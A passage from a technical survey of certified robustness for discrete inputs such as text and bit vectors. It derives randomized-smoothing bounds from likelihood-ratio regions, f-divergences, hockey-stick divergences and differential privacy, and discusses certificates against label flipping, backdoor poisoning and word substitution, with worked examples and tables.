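A region's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations with the same k − a. For r = 2, the region with ratio 1 contains the copies where both tokens differ from the original's and the adversary's, which have probability 0.63499, and the copies with one original token and one of the adversary's, which have probability 0.00125. If a token can take only two values, every token is either the original's or the adversary's, so k + a = r. The difference k − a then changes in steps of two, which leaves r + 1 regions.

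Chen and colleagues compute the same probabilities for text by counting how many of the changed tokens in a copy differ from x and how many differ from x'. These counts are u and v restricted to the changed tokens. Masking is simpler still because its bound, derived earlier, needs only two regions.

### One least p_A for each radius

The regions are the same for every text, so one calculation per radius is enough. To obtain the thresholds listed earlier for the digit images, Lee and colleagues add regions until their total probability under x' reaches one half. Their total probability under x is then the minimum p_A for that radius. This threshold depends on the noise, the number of possible values and r, but not on the model or the input. Certifying a text then means estimating its p_A and finding the largest radius whose threshold it exceeds.

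When x and x' differ in four bits and each bit flips with probability 0.2, the regions where zero, one or two of those bits flip from their values in x have a total probability of 0.9728 on x and 0.1808 on x'. Reaching one half on x' takes another 0.3192 from the region with three flips. The likelihood ratio of x to x' there is 1/16, so this adds 0.3192/16 = 0.01995 on x. p_A must therefore be at least 0.99275 for the bound on x' to reach one half.

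The next table lists the requirements for 256 values at 80% noise, and the certified accuracy Lee and colleagues measured on ImageNet at that noise level.

| Changed positions r | Least p_A, 256 values, β = 0.8 | ImageNet certified accuracy, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69686 | 44.8% |
| 2 | 0.85374 | 39.4% |
| 3 | 0.97899 | 27.0% |
| 4 | 0.99494 | 21.8% |
| 5 | 0.99619 | 21.2% |
| 6 | 0.99744 | 19.0% |

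Certified accuracy on the photographs plateaus as it does on the digits, but at a different radius. It falls by only 0.6 points between four and five changed values, where the requirement rises by little more than 0.001.

These requirements also explain some of the zeros in the ImageNet results. With 50% noise, Lee and colleagues certified 38.8% of the images against two changed values and none against three. Certifying an image against two changes requires a p_A of at least 0.99902, and three changes require at least 0.99999. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on p_A cannot exceed about 0.99993, even if every copy gets the same label. So no image could have been certified against three changes, however good the network was.

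A system with a different voting threshold needs its own table. For example, if a safety filter raises an alarm when 20% of the copies look harmful, the minimum p_A for one changed bit at a flip probability of 0.2 falls from 0.875 to 0.8, because the region where that bit keeps its original value already has probability 0.2 under x'.

### Separate rates for ones and zeros

A single flip probability is as unsuitable for sparse word lists as for sparse links. Bojchevski and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML, a citation network whose 2,810 nodes are scientific articles. Each article has a list of 2,879 bits that record which words occur in its abstract, and on average only about 51 are ones. Flipping every bit with probability 0.1 removes about five real words and adds about 283 random ones. That probability was the highest single rate at which accuracy stayed reasonable.

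Let p₋ be the probability of flipping a one and p₊ that of flipping a zero. Two rates might seem to require more regions, but for bits there are still only r + 1. Suppose the adversary deletes a word, so that x has a one where x' has a zero. If the noise leaves the one in place, that position contributes (1 − p₋)/p₊ to the likelihood ratio, and if it flips the one, p₋/(1 − p₊). The flip has multiplied the ratio by

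p₊p₋ / ((1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)).

For a word that the adversary adds, the contributions are (1 − p₊)/p₋ without a flip and p₊/(1 − p₋) with one, so a flip multiplies the ratio by the same number as it does for a removed word. The ratio therefore depends on how many changed positions the noise flips, not on which of them were additions or removals. The region probabilities do depend on the mix of additions and removals, and they follow a Poisson-binomial distribution, which counts successes in trials with unequal chances. When there are more than two possible values and zeros have their own rate, some of these ratios no longer coincide, and Bojchevski and colleagues put the number of regions at no more than (r+1)².

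The certificates cover changes to the word lists used by a graph neural network, which labels an article using its own words, its neighbours' words and the links between articles. The table gives the largest certified number of changed words, averaged over articles. Each average appears to assume an adversary who makes only the kind of change it counts.

| Rate for ones, p₋ | Rate for zeros, p₊ | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
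|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

With a deletion rate of 0.6 and an addition rate of 0.01, the noise removes about 30 real words and adds about 28 random ones, so the copies look much less like random lists. The separate rates also improve the region bound. If p_A is 0.997 in both cases, the single rate of 0.1 certifies two changes, while the separate rates certify ten deletions or three additions. These figures are close to the measured averages, so the change in noise can explain most of the gain even if the network votes no more consistently.

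The gain is smaller for an ordinary Hamming budget because it also lets the adversary add words. The certified radius can't exceed the figure for additions, so at these rates it averages at most 3.38, compared with 2.03 for the single rate.

The last row of the table shows how much the bounds for adversarial deletions and additions can differ. If the noise only deletes words, a copy of x that retains a word the adversary deleted cannot have come from x'. After r deletions by the adversary, the bound is p_adv = 1 − (1 − p_A)/p₋^r, which can stay above one half for many deletions if p_A is close to 1. After r additions, it is p_A · p₋^r. With p₋ = 0.8, this is below one half at four additions even if every copy of x gets the right label.

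Certifying an article took about 0.54 seconds, and nearly all of that went on running the network to estimate p_A.

### Noise without a small partition

The number of regions grows when different parts of the input have different noise. Bojchevski and colleagues also certify changes to the links and the words together, with separate rates for each. Each region then combines one region for the links with one for the words, so the total is the product of the two counts. With ten groups and up to five changes in each, there would be 6¹⁰ regions, or about 60 million. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) also gives each output of a model its own noise, heavier at some input positions than at others.

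If replacements are drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the bound is practical to compute at small radii even when every token has its own noise level. Each changed token has three possible outcomes, so r changes give at most 3^r regions, which is 243 for five changes but about 3.5 billion for twenty. The bound only needs to be computed for the r positions with the least noise, because they are always the worst case. Adding more noise to a lightly altered token produces a heavily altered one, so a test that can detect changes at noisy positions can do at least as well at less noisy ones.

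The region bound is harder to compute when noise affects several positions together. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, divide the input into rows, such as the word lists of separate articles, choose some rows at random and add noise only to those. If a row in the noisy copy is the same as in x, the noise may have skipped it or left it unchanged. They remove this ambiguity by adding a column to the classifier's input that marks which rows received noise.

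The calculation then has two steps. Suppose each row is chosen with probability 0.8, the noise flips bits in chosen rows with probability 0.2, the adversary changes one bit in one row, and p_A is 0.95. In 20% of the copies, the changed row is not chosen and shows whether the copy came from x or x', so those votes are counted as lost, as they are for masking. That leaves 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, which is 93.75% of the other copies. For one changed bit, the ordinary region bound reduces 0.9375 to 0.75, so p_adv = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

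The extra column makes the certificate easy to compute but can weaken it. The bound must allow for classifiers that use the column, even if the base classifier doesn't. The bound is tight for this larger set, but a bound that covers only classifiers without the column as input could be higher.

Synonym lists break the symmetry between altered texts and can increase the number of regions. If two words have different lists with different probabilities, each possible replacement can have its own likelihood ratio. Short lists with a regular structure may still allow a small partition, but synonym lists in general do not. Deleting whole words also breaks the method, because the words after a deletion move and the shared positions no longer line up.

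The cancellation fails completely when a language model produces the random copies by paraphrasing. The probability of each output word depends on the rest of the sentence, so changing one input word can alter the probabilities everywhere. The tight knapsack bound of Chen and colleagues is defined for this noise too, but its direct algorithm goes through every possible copy. A text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10²²⁴ possible copies, far too many to compute the bound this way.

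## Bounds from divergences between the noise distributions

The region bound requires every likelihood ratio between copies of x and copies of x', and the probability of each. When several kinds of noise act together, there may be too many ratios to list. A looser certificate needs only a divergence, a single number that measures how far apart two distributions are. If random copies of x and x' have nearly the same distribution, every set of copies has nearly the same probability under both. The copies that f labels c form one such set, so c's share of the vote can't change much.

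Most of the divergences in this field belong to one family, the f-divergences. The "f" is a convex function, written φ below because f already stands for the base classifier. Let w(z) = P(z|x')/P(z|x), the inverse of the likelihood ratio used so far, and let φ(1) = 0. The f-divergence is

D = Σ P(z|x) φ(w(z)).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, because w is then 1 everywhere.

To get from D to the vote, sort the copies by the label f gives them, and let p' be the probability that f gives c on copies of x'. Among the copies labelled c, the average of w, weighted by P(z|x), is p'/p_A. Among the others it is (1 − p')/(1 − p_A). The average of a convex function is never below the function of the average, so

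p_A φ(p'/p_A) + (1 − p_A) φ((1 − p')/(1 − p_A)) ≤ D.

The left side is the same divergence, computed from the two vote shares alone. It grows as p' moves away from p_A, so the smallest p' that satisfies the inequality is a valid p_adv.

### Five divergences on one flipped bit

Total variation uses φ(w) = |w − 1|/2. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event, so p_adv = p_A − TV. In the running example, where the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2 and p_A = 0.9, changing one bit gives TV = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and p_adv = 0.30.

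Differential privacy limits the ratios between probabilities instead of their differences. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε. Here the input is the database and the changed tokens are the records. Applying the limit to the votes for c gives p' ≥ p_A/e^ε, and applying it to all the other votes gives p' ≥ 1 − e^ε(1 − p_A). For one changed bit, e^ε is 4, so the lower bounds are 0.225 and 0.60, and we can use the larger one.

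The chi-square divergence uses φ(w) = (w − 1)². It equals M − 1, where M = Σ P(z|x')²/P(z|x) is the average of w over copies of x', often called the expected likelihood ratio. Solving the inequality gives

p_adv = p_A − √(χ² p_A(1 − p_A)).

For one bit, M = 0.04/0.8 + 0.64/0.2 = 3.25, so χ² is 2.25 and p_adv is 0.45.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, uses φ(w) = w ln w, which makes it the average of ln w over copies of x'. For one bit it is 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.832. The inequality has no closed solution for p', but a numerical search gives about 0.37. A certificate only has to show that p' stays above one half, and setting p' = 1/2 does give a closed condition:

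KL < −½ ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)).

Rényi divergences connect the last three measures. The divergence of order α is

R_α = ln(Σ P(z|x')^α P(z|x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals ln M at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest w as α goes to infinity. With one changed bit, raising the order therefore improves the bound from 0.37 near α = 1 to 0.45 at α = 2, and then towards 0.60, which is the privacy bound.

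### Adding up over tokens

If the noise acts on each token independently, w is a product of one factor per position. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at its positions. Rényi divergences add up in the same way, because the sum over all copies factorises into a product of sums, one per position, before the logarithm is taken. Positions that the adversary doesn't change contribute nothing. With bit flips, r changes therefore give a KL divergence of 0.832r and an M of 3.25^r, without any need to count regions.

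Total variation is not additive across changed bits. It is 0.6 for one changed bit and also 0.6 for two. Multiplying the overlaps gives a general upper bound of 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84 for two bits, but using this bound instead of the exact 0.6 would lower p_adv from 0.30 to 0.06.

The table compares the bounds on p_adv at p_A = 0.9, using the true total variation.

| Bound | One changed bit | Two changed bits |
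|---|---|---|
| Regions (exact) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Differential privacy | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| Chi-square | 0.45 | none |
| KL | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For one bit, the privacy bound is exact and the total variation bound is the worst. For two bits, the total variation bound is exact, the privacy bound is almost worthless, and the chi-square bound is negative, which is no bound. Changing the Rényi order helps a little with two bits, but the best order, near 0.6, still gives only about 0.13.

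The bound also depends on the order of the two distributions, because KL and chi-square are not symmetric in general. For bit flips, exchanging x and x' leaves the divergences unchanged but changes where the vote shares appear in the inequality. Chi-square then gives 0.25 for one bit and 0.077 for two, which is worse than the original order for one bit and better for two.

### Replacing the reachable distributions with a ball

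*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) puts all these bounds into one optimization problem. The adversary can reach one distribution of copies for each permitted x', and these distributions form a scattered set that is hard to work with. The framework replaces this set with a ball containing every distribution whose divergence from the distribution of copies of x is at most τ. If τ is at least as large as the divergence for every permitted x', the ball contains everything the adversary can reach, so the adversary cannot change a label that wins under every distribution in the ball.

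Let ψ(z) be the quantity whose average has to stay positive, for example the classifier's score for c minus its score for a rival. The task is to choose w(z) ≥ 0 so as to

minimise Σ P(z|x) w(z) ψ(z)

subject to Σ P(z|x) w(z) = 1 and Σ P(z|x) φ(w(z)) ≤ τ.

This has one unknown per copy, but the ball is convex, so we can attach a multiplier κ to the first constraint and a multiplier θ ≥ 0 to the second. The best w(z) can then be found for each copy separately, which leaves the dual problem

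maximise κ − θτ − Σ P(z|x) max_w [(κ − ψ(z))w − θφ(w)].

The dual has two unknowns, κ and θ, however many copies of x there are. Its sum is an average over those copies, which sampling can estimate. Any choice of κ and θ gives a valid lower bound, so stopping the solver early can't produce a false certificate, though it may miss a valid one. Each additional divergence adds one multiplier.

When only p_A is known, the problem reduces to the inequality between vote shares. The ball cannot give a better bound because it contains a distribution that reaches the limit. Multiplying the probability of every copy labelled c by p'/p_A, and that of every other copy by (1 − p')/(1 − p_A), gives this distribution.

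But there may be no text x' whose copies follow that distribution, and this makes the bound loose. For one changed bit, the worst distribution in the KL ball makes every copy not labelled c about 6.3 times as likely as before, although changing one bit can make a copy at most four times as likely.

### Hockey-stick divergences give back the region bound

One family of divergences loses nothing. For a number λ ≥ 0, define

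E_λ = Σ max(0, P(z|x') − λP(z|x)).

For λ ≥ 1 this is the hockey-stick divergence of order λ, named after the graph of max(0, w − λ), which is flat and then rises. For smaller λ the standard definition subtracts 1 − λ. E_λ is also the largest value that P(A|x') − λP(A|x) can take for any set of copies A. If A is the set of copies that f does not label c, this gives

p' ≥ 1 − λ(1 − p_A) − E_λ.

Each λ gives a valid bound. The best of them equals the region bound, because choosing λ is the dual of the linear program that defines the region bound. To see this, take any candidate classifier h with Σ h(z)P(z|x) = p_A. For any λ,

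Σ h(z)P(z|x') = λp_A + Σ h(z)[P(z|x') − λP(z|x)].

Since h lies between 0 and 1, the last sum is at least the sum of the negative brackets. All the brackets add up to 1 − λ and the positive ones add up to E_λ, so the negative ones add up to 1 − λ − E_λ. The vote on x' is therefore at least λp_A + 1 − λ − E_λ, which is the hockey-stick bound again.

The inequality becomes an equality for the greedy classifier when λ = 1/η_H, where η_H is the likelihood ratio of the region in which the greedy rule stops. The greedy classifier always outputs c where the bracket is negative and never where it is positive. The bracket is zero in the region where the rule stops, so the classifier's output there doesn't matter. The hockey-stick bound at this λ therefore equals the greedy total, and no other λ gives a larger bound.

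Dvijotham and colleagues proved the general result, which also covers more than two labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) restates it using two orders. One gives a lower bound on the vote for c, and the other gives an upper bound of λp_B + E_λ on the runner-up's vote, where p_B is the runner-up's share on x.

### Why the best divergence changes

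The total variation and differential privacy bounds are special cases of the hockey-stick bound. Total variation is E_1, and the privacy bound on the other labels' votes uses λ = e^ε, the point at which E_λ reaches zero. For one changed bit and p_A = 0.9, the greedy rule stops in the region with ratio 1/4, so the right order is λ = 4 and the privacy bound is exact. For two bits it stops in the region with ratio 1, so the right order is λ = 1 and the total variation bound is exact. For three bits the right order is 4 again, but e^ε is now 64. Since E_4 is 0.48, the hockey-stick bound is 1 − 0.4 − 0.48 = 0.12, compared with 0.108 from total variation and 0.014 from the privacy bound.

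Which bound is tightest also depends on p_A. If p_A is 0.97 instead of 0.90, the greedy rule for two changed bits stops in the region with ratio 1/16. The privacy bound is then exact at 0.52, while total variation gives 0.37. The earlier table is misleading about two changed bits because it compares the bounds at a p_A of 0.90, where none of them can certify anything. It would be better to compare the p_A that each bound requires for a certificate.

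| Changed bits r | Regions | Privacy | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | 0.9160 | 0.9501 |
| 2 | 0.9688 | 0.9688 | 0.9757 | 0.9909 |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 0.9922 | 0.9927 | 0.9983 |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 0.9980 | 0.9978 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.9970 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 |

The table omits total variation because it would need p_A above 1.1 to certify anything here, and a probability can't exceed 1. The privacy bound is exact for up to three changes, but beyond that it is looser than even the chi-square bound.

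For text, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, uniform noise replaces 80% of them, and the adversary changes one. The region bound and the total variation bound both require p_A above 0.70, while the KL bound requires 0.993, the chi-square bound 0.9998 and the privacy bound 0.9999. The adversary's token is about 7,500 times as likely to appear in a noisy copy of x' as in a noisy copy of x. Total variation depends only on the 20% of copies in which this token survives, while the other measures also depend on the size of that ratio.

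Masking noise is the extreme case because a copy that shows the adversary's word can't come from x. KL, chi-square and the privacy factor are therefore infinite and give no certificate. Total variation is 1 − β^r, which gives the exact masking bound at every radius. Rose and Oprea prove more generally that if two distributions give equal probability to every copy that both can produce, their total variation determines every other f-divergence between them.

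### Differential privacy for synonym substitution

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies the privacy bound to an adversary who replaces up to L words with synonyms. Its method, WordDP, averages the classifier's scores over randomly altered sentences. It certifies label c if c's average score is more than e^(2ε) times that of every other label. The exponent is 2ε because the attack can divide c's average score by up to e^ε and multiply another label's by up to e^ε.

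The WordDP condition is stricter than necessary when there are only two labels. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and e^ε = 4, it fails because 0.9 is less than 16 × 0.1. The privacy bound above still certifies the prediction, since it gives 0.60, which is more than 0.5. The WordDP condition is too strict because it allows c to fall to 0.225 while the rival rises only to 0.4, even though the two scores must add up to 1.

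The noise comes from the exponential mechanism, a standard way to make a private random choice from a list. Here the list contains the sentences within L synonym substitutions. Sentences whose scores are close to the input's are more likely to be chosen, and ε controls how much more likely. The difference can't be very large if the certificate is to hold. With two labels and an average score of 0.9, e^ε has to stay below 3, so the most likely sentence is at most 1.73 times as likely as the least likely.

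Sampling from the exact distribution would require running the classifier on every sentence in the list. Wang and colleagues instead draw n sentences uniformly and weight their scores, which takes n + 1 runs. They report higher accuracy than earlier defences and inference more than 30 times as efficient as that of the leading certified method.

However, the privacy argument seems to assume that x and x' have the same list of candidate sentences, which is not always true. If L = 1, x is "a good film" and x' is "a great film", then "a great movie" is one substitution away from x' but two from x. The noise can therefore produce it from x' but not from x, and no finite ε covers that case. The lists are the same if the noise may replace every word and, as the article assumes, synonyms form closed groups. With a smaller L, the stated guarantee would need a different proof.

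### Flipped training labels

The same bounds apply when the adversary changes the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) covers an adversary who flips r of the n training labels, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. The labels form a string of bits, and the noise flips each bit with probability β. The "base classifier" is the whole process of training on the noisy labels and then classifying one test example.

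The KL divergence for r flipped labels is r(1 − 2β) ln((1 − β)/β). Combining this with the KL condition certifies every r up to

−ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)) / (2(1 − 2β) ln((1 − β)/β)).

Training thousands of networks on different noisy labels would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed features. Its output for a test example is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights don't depend on the labels, so one calculation covers every possible set of flips. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent terms is far from its average, then gives a lower bound on p_A. The method draws no random samples, so its certificates hold with certainty instead of at 95% or 99.9% confidence.

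This also allows p_A to be far closer to 1 than sampling could establish. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, the noise rate was 0.0001. At that rate, certifying 23 flips with the KL condition requires the probability of the wrong label to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. The classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test photographs. A simple attack with at most 23 flips changed an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of the test photographs.

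On CIFAR10, which has ten classes and 50,000 small training photographs, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above chance up to 427. For IMDB film reviews, the features were averages of word vectors, and accuracy without an adversary was only about 79%. All these certificates assume that the adversary can't alter the features. The Dogfish features, for example, came from a network trained on other photographs.

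Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the region bound certifies about twice as many flips as the KL bound for the same p_A. At low noise, the region bound allows the wrong label a probability of about ½(β/(1 − β))^r, while the KL bound allows only about ¼(β/(1 − β))^(2r), and doubling the exponent halves the radius. For 23 flips on Dogfish, the region bound would allow any probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹³. Computing this threshold wouldn't have required the long calculation over regions, because at this noise level the one-line privacy bound is exact for any number of flips in a training set of 1,800.

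### Using the variance of the scores

For chi-square, the dual problem has a solution that one can work out by hand. If ψ(z) is the classifier's score for c, the average score on copies of x' is at least

mean − √(χ² × variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the score on copies of x. When f returns only labels, the score is 0 or 1, its variance is p_A(1 − p_A), and the formula is the chi-square bound from before. When f returns probabilities, the variance may be much smaller.

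Suppose the average score is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1. For two changed bits, χ² is 3.25² − 1 = 9.5625, so the average score on x' is at least 0.59. The region bound gives only 0.30 because it uses the mean but not the standard deviation. It is still tight, since some classifier with a mean of 0.9 reaches 0.30, but that classifier's scores must have a standard deviation above 0.1.

The certificate for discrete data in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* relies on this inequality. Noise that varies by position makes regions awkward to count, but the variance condition becomes a sum of costs. Each changed position costs ln M for the noise at that position, and the label is safe while the total is below

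ln(1 + (mean − ½)²/variance).

In the example the limit is ln 17, or 2.83. Changing a bit that the noise flips with probability 0.2 adds 1.18 to the total, while changing one that it flips with probability 0.4 adds only 0.15. The certificate therefore covers two changes to bits of the first kind or 18 to bits of the second. The variance also has to be estimated from random copies, which adds further sampling error.

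### Combining different kinds of noise

Divergences remain in use mainly because they are easy to combine. When groups of positions have their own noise, the groups' region counts multiply, while KL needs only one number per group, and these numbers are added. Hockey-stick divergences need more work, but still less than a full list of regions. For two independent parts of an input, one computes E_(λ/w₁) for the second part at each possible value w₁ for the first, then averages the results over copies of x'.

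For example, with two changed bits and λ = 1, the first bit has w₁ = 4 in 80% of the copies of x' and w₁ = 1/4 in the rest. The second bit has E_(1/4) = 0.75 and E_4 = 0, so the average is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, which equals the total variation found earlier.

A divergence also can't grow when both distributions pass through the same random process, so one can track it through a long computation. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The server limits the size of the model's parameters and adds Gaussian noise to them after each round. The analysis treats each round as a random step and tracks how close the poisoned model stays to the clean one.

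Rose and Oprea take the idea furthest, with an adversary who can attack both the training data and the test input. In a backdoor attack, someone alters training examples so that the model learns to respond to a hidden trigger, then puts the trigger into an input. The framework specifies separately how many training examples the adversary may change, how far the features of each may move, whether labels may change, and how far the test input may move. The adversary may replace examples but not add or remove any.

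The defence trains many models, each on k examples drawn at random with replacement from the n available, and combines their predictions by vote. It can also add noise to the features and labels of the chosen examples and to the test input. A region bound for this procedure is intractable in general, because the probability of a noisy training set is a sum over all the ways of drawing it. There are about 10⁴⁷⁸ ways to draw 100 examples from 60,000.

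The framework avoids this sum by pairing each draw from the clean data with the same draw from the poisoned data. The divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their paired parts. For the types of noise considered, the bound for a pair depends only on s, the number of altered examples in the draw. This leaves k + 1 cases, weighted by the binomial distribution of s.

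Suppose each model learns from 30 examples, the adversary has flipped 1% of the labels, and there are two classes. Without label noise, a draw that includes any altered example counts as lost. This happens in 26% of draws, so the bound is p_A − 0.26. If the noise also flips each label with probability 0.2, a draw with one or two altered examples contributes a total variation of 0.6, and the average total variation over all draws is about 0.16. The bound improves to p_A − 0.16, but p_A will fall because the models learn from worse labels.

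The same calculation also covers test-time noise. Rose and Oprea rederive a result of Aman Saxena and colleagues for a scheme that splits the training data into N buckets, trains one model on each, and picks a model at random. If the adversary has altered r of the buckets, then for λ ≥ 1 the combined divergence is at most r/N + (1 − r/N)E_λ, where E_λ is the divergence for the noise on the test input alone. With 5 of 100 buckets altered, one changed bit in the test input, and p_A = 0.9, the order λ = 4 gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.55 on the label's probability under attack. This is above 1/2, so the same vote certifies the label against both attacks together.

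Averaging over draws can loosen the bound. Rose and Oprea show that it does so by exactly the amount the divergence would increase if one also knew which examples were drawn. Averaging therefore doesn't loosen the bound if the draw can already be identified from the noisy training set, as it can when the examples are all distinct and are sampled without noise. In that case, the framework reproduces the certificate that Jinyuan Jia and colleagues derived in 2021 for sampling without noise.

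It also reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, a 2022 method that combines sampling with random flips of discrete features and labels. BagFlip's proof assumes that the learner knows which examples were drawn. Its learners don't use that information, so they may be more robust than the certificate guarantees, much as the extra column in hierarchical smoothing can weaken that method's bound. The new calculation is faster when the adversary may change only a few features of each example, because its running time depends on that number instead of the total number of features. It also allows labels and features to have different noise, which BagFlip does not.

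The experiments use images, with 10,000 models for each version of MNIST and 1,000 for each version of CIFAR10. The clearest gain was against backdoors on the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, where each altered image could move by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training images altered, the framework certified more than 45% of the test images. RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. At 2%, RAB's training set contains all 260 or so altered images, while a random draw of 100 images contains two on average.

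Limiting how far each image may move helped only when the limit was small. On the full set of digits, a limit of 1 gave much larger certificates than sampling alone, but at a limit of 2 the advantage almost disappeared. Label noise improved on plain sampling only on the two-class tasks. For the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea suggest that label noise does more damage than feature noise because an image remains recognisable when many pixels are slightly wrong, whereas its label is the only indication of what to learn. They have no general rule yet for dividing the randomness between sampling fewer examples and adding more noise to each.

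## Random masking and word replacement

The noise determines how large p_A is and how much an adversary can reduce it. Heavier noise hides more of the adversary's words, but also more of the text the classifier needs. The kinds of noise covered here keep the number of tokens the same, so the positions in x, x' and their noisy copies line up.

### Masking each token independently

The masking bound derived earlier, p_adv = p_A − (1 − β^r), keeps c's votes only on the copies in which the noise masks all r changed tokens. It stays above one half as long as

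r < ln(3/2 − p_A) / ln β.

For a different voting threshold τ, Chen and colleagues replace 3/2 in the formula with 1 + τ. With β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, as in the first masking example, the limit is 5.67. A sixth change would cut c's guaranteed share of the vote from 0.540 to 0.481, so the certified radius is 5.

A perfect classifier, with p_A = 1, would do only slightly better. Its limit is 6.58, so the radius can't exceed 6. After seven changes, 52% of the copies of x' contain at least one new word, and no copy of x has that word in that position. Even unanimous votes on copies of x therefore give no information about the votes on that 52%.

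The only way to raise this ceiling is to mask more words. The table shows the effect on a 43-word text, the average length in AG News.

| β | Words left visible, on average | Largest possible radius | p_A needed for r = 1 | p_A needed for r = 3 | p_A needed for r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.7 | 12.9 | 1 | 0.800 | none | none |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.988 | none |
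| 0.9 | 4.3 | 6 | 0.600 | 0.771 | 0.910 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 13 | 0.550 | 0.643 | 0.726 |

Heavy masking works only on texts with many clues to the label. Suppose f outputs c exactly when at least one of m topic words is visible. Then p_A = 1 − β^m, and the condition for a certificate becomes β^r − β^m > 1/2. With fewer than five topic words, no masking rate β satisfies this condition, even for r = 1. Certifying five changes requires at least 23 topic words, which is more than half the words in an average AG News item.

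### Masking a fixed share

In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a masking certificate for images in which every copy keeps exactly the same number of pixels. Zeng and colleagues adapted it to text under the name RanMASK. Each copy keeps k of the n words, chosen evenly at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Of these choices, C(n − r, k) avoid all the changed words, so the adversary can influence a share of the vote equal to

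Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

This hypergeometric form of the masking bound gives p_adv = p_A − Δ. For 20 words with two kept and five changed, 105 of the 190 possible copies mask all the changed words, so Δ is 85/190, or 0.447. Independent masking at the same average rate gives a smaller Δ of 0.410. Δ is larger when the number of masks is fixed because each mask used on a changed word leaves one fewer for the others. The first changed word is masked with probability 18/20. If it is masked, the second is masked with probability 17/19, and the probability keeps falling for each later changed word as long as all the earlier ones are masked.

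The advantage of independent masking comes from copies that are nearly useless, though. It masks all 20 words in 12% of the copies, and f gives these blank copies the same label whatever the text was. If the text has any other label, p_A can't exceed 0.878, which certifies at most four changes. The fixed version never produces a blank copy, and it certifies five changes if p_A is above 0.947. The choice hardly matters on longer texts. For 230 words with 23 kept, five changes can lower p_A by up to 0.412 with fixed masking and 0.410 with independent masking.

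A fixed share also makes the number of possible copies finite and sometimes small. A 20-word text with five words masked has only 15,504 different copies, about three times the 5,000 that Zeng and colleagues sample for each certificate. Running f on all of them would give p_A exactly. Zeng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every copy and give the figure of 1,860,480 for this example, but that figure counts each set of five words once for every order in which they could be picked.

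Jinyuan Jia and colleagues derive a certificate they call almost tight, which uses the fact that the number of copies is finite. Since p_A must be a whole number of copies divided by C(n, k), they can round an estimated lower limit up to the next possible value. With 190 copies, a limit of 0.948 becomes 181/190, or 0.953. With 43 words and four kept, there are 123,410 copies, so rounding adds less than 0.00001.

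Their certificate covers top-k predictions, where it guarantees only that the label stays among the k with the most votes. To push a label out of the top three, an adversary has to raise three rivals to its level, which means splitting the captured votes among them. If f is right on every copy of x, the adversary must capture three quarters of the votes, instead of the half needed when only the top label counts. For a 43-word text with four words kept, the largest possible radius rises from 6 to 12.

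### What RanMASK certified

Zeng and colleagues' base classifier was RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words. They then trained it to classify masked texts, drawing new random masks at every training step. The table gives their results on AG News and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The median radius counts misclassified texts as failures.

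| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius, as printed | Largest possible radius for 43 words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 | 49.6% | none |

At every masking rate up to 80%, the printed AG News median radius is one more than the largest possible radius, which is consistent with the counting error described earlier. The corrected medians equal the largest possible radius, so a better classifier could not have raised them. At 90% masking, the corrected median is 4 and the largest possible radius is 6, so the classifier's mistakes on masked copies limit the radius.

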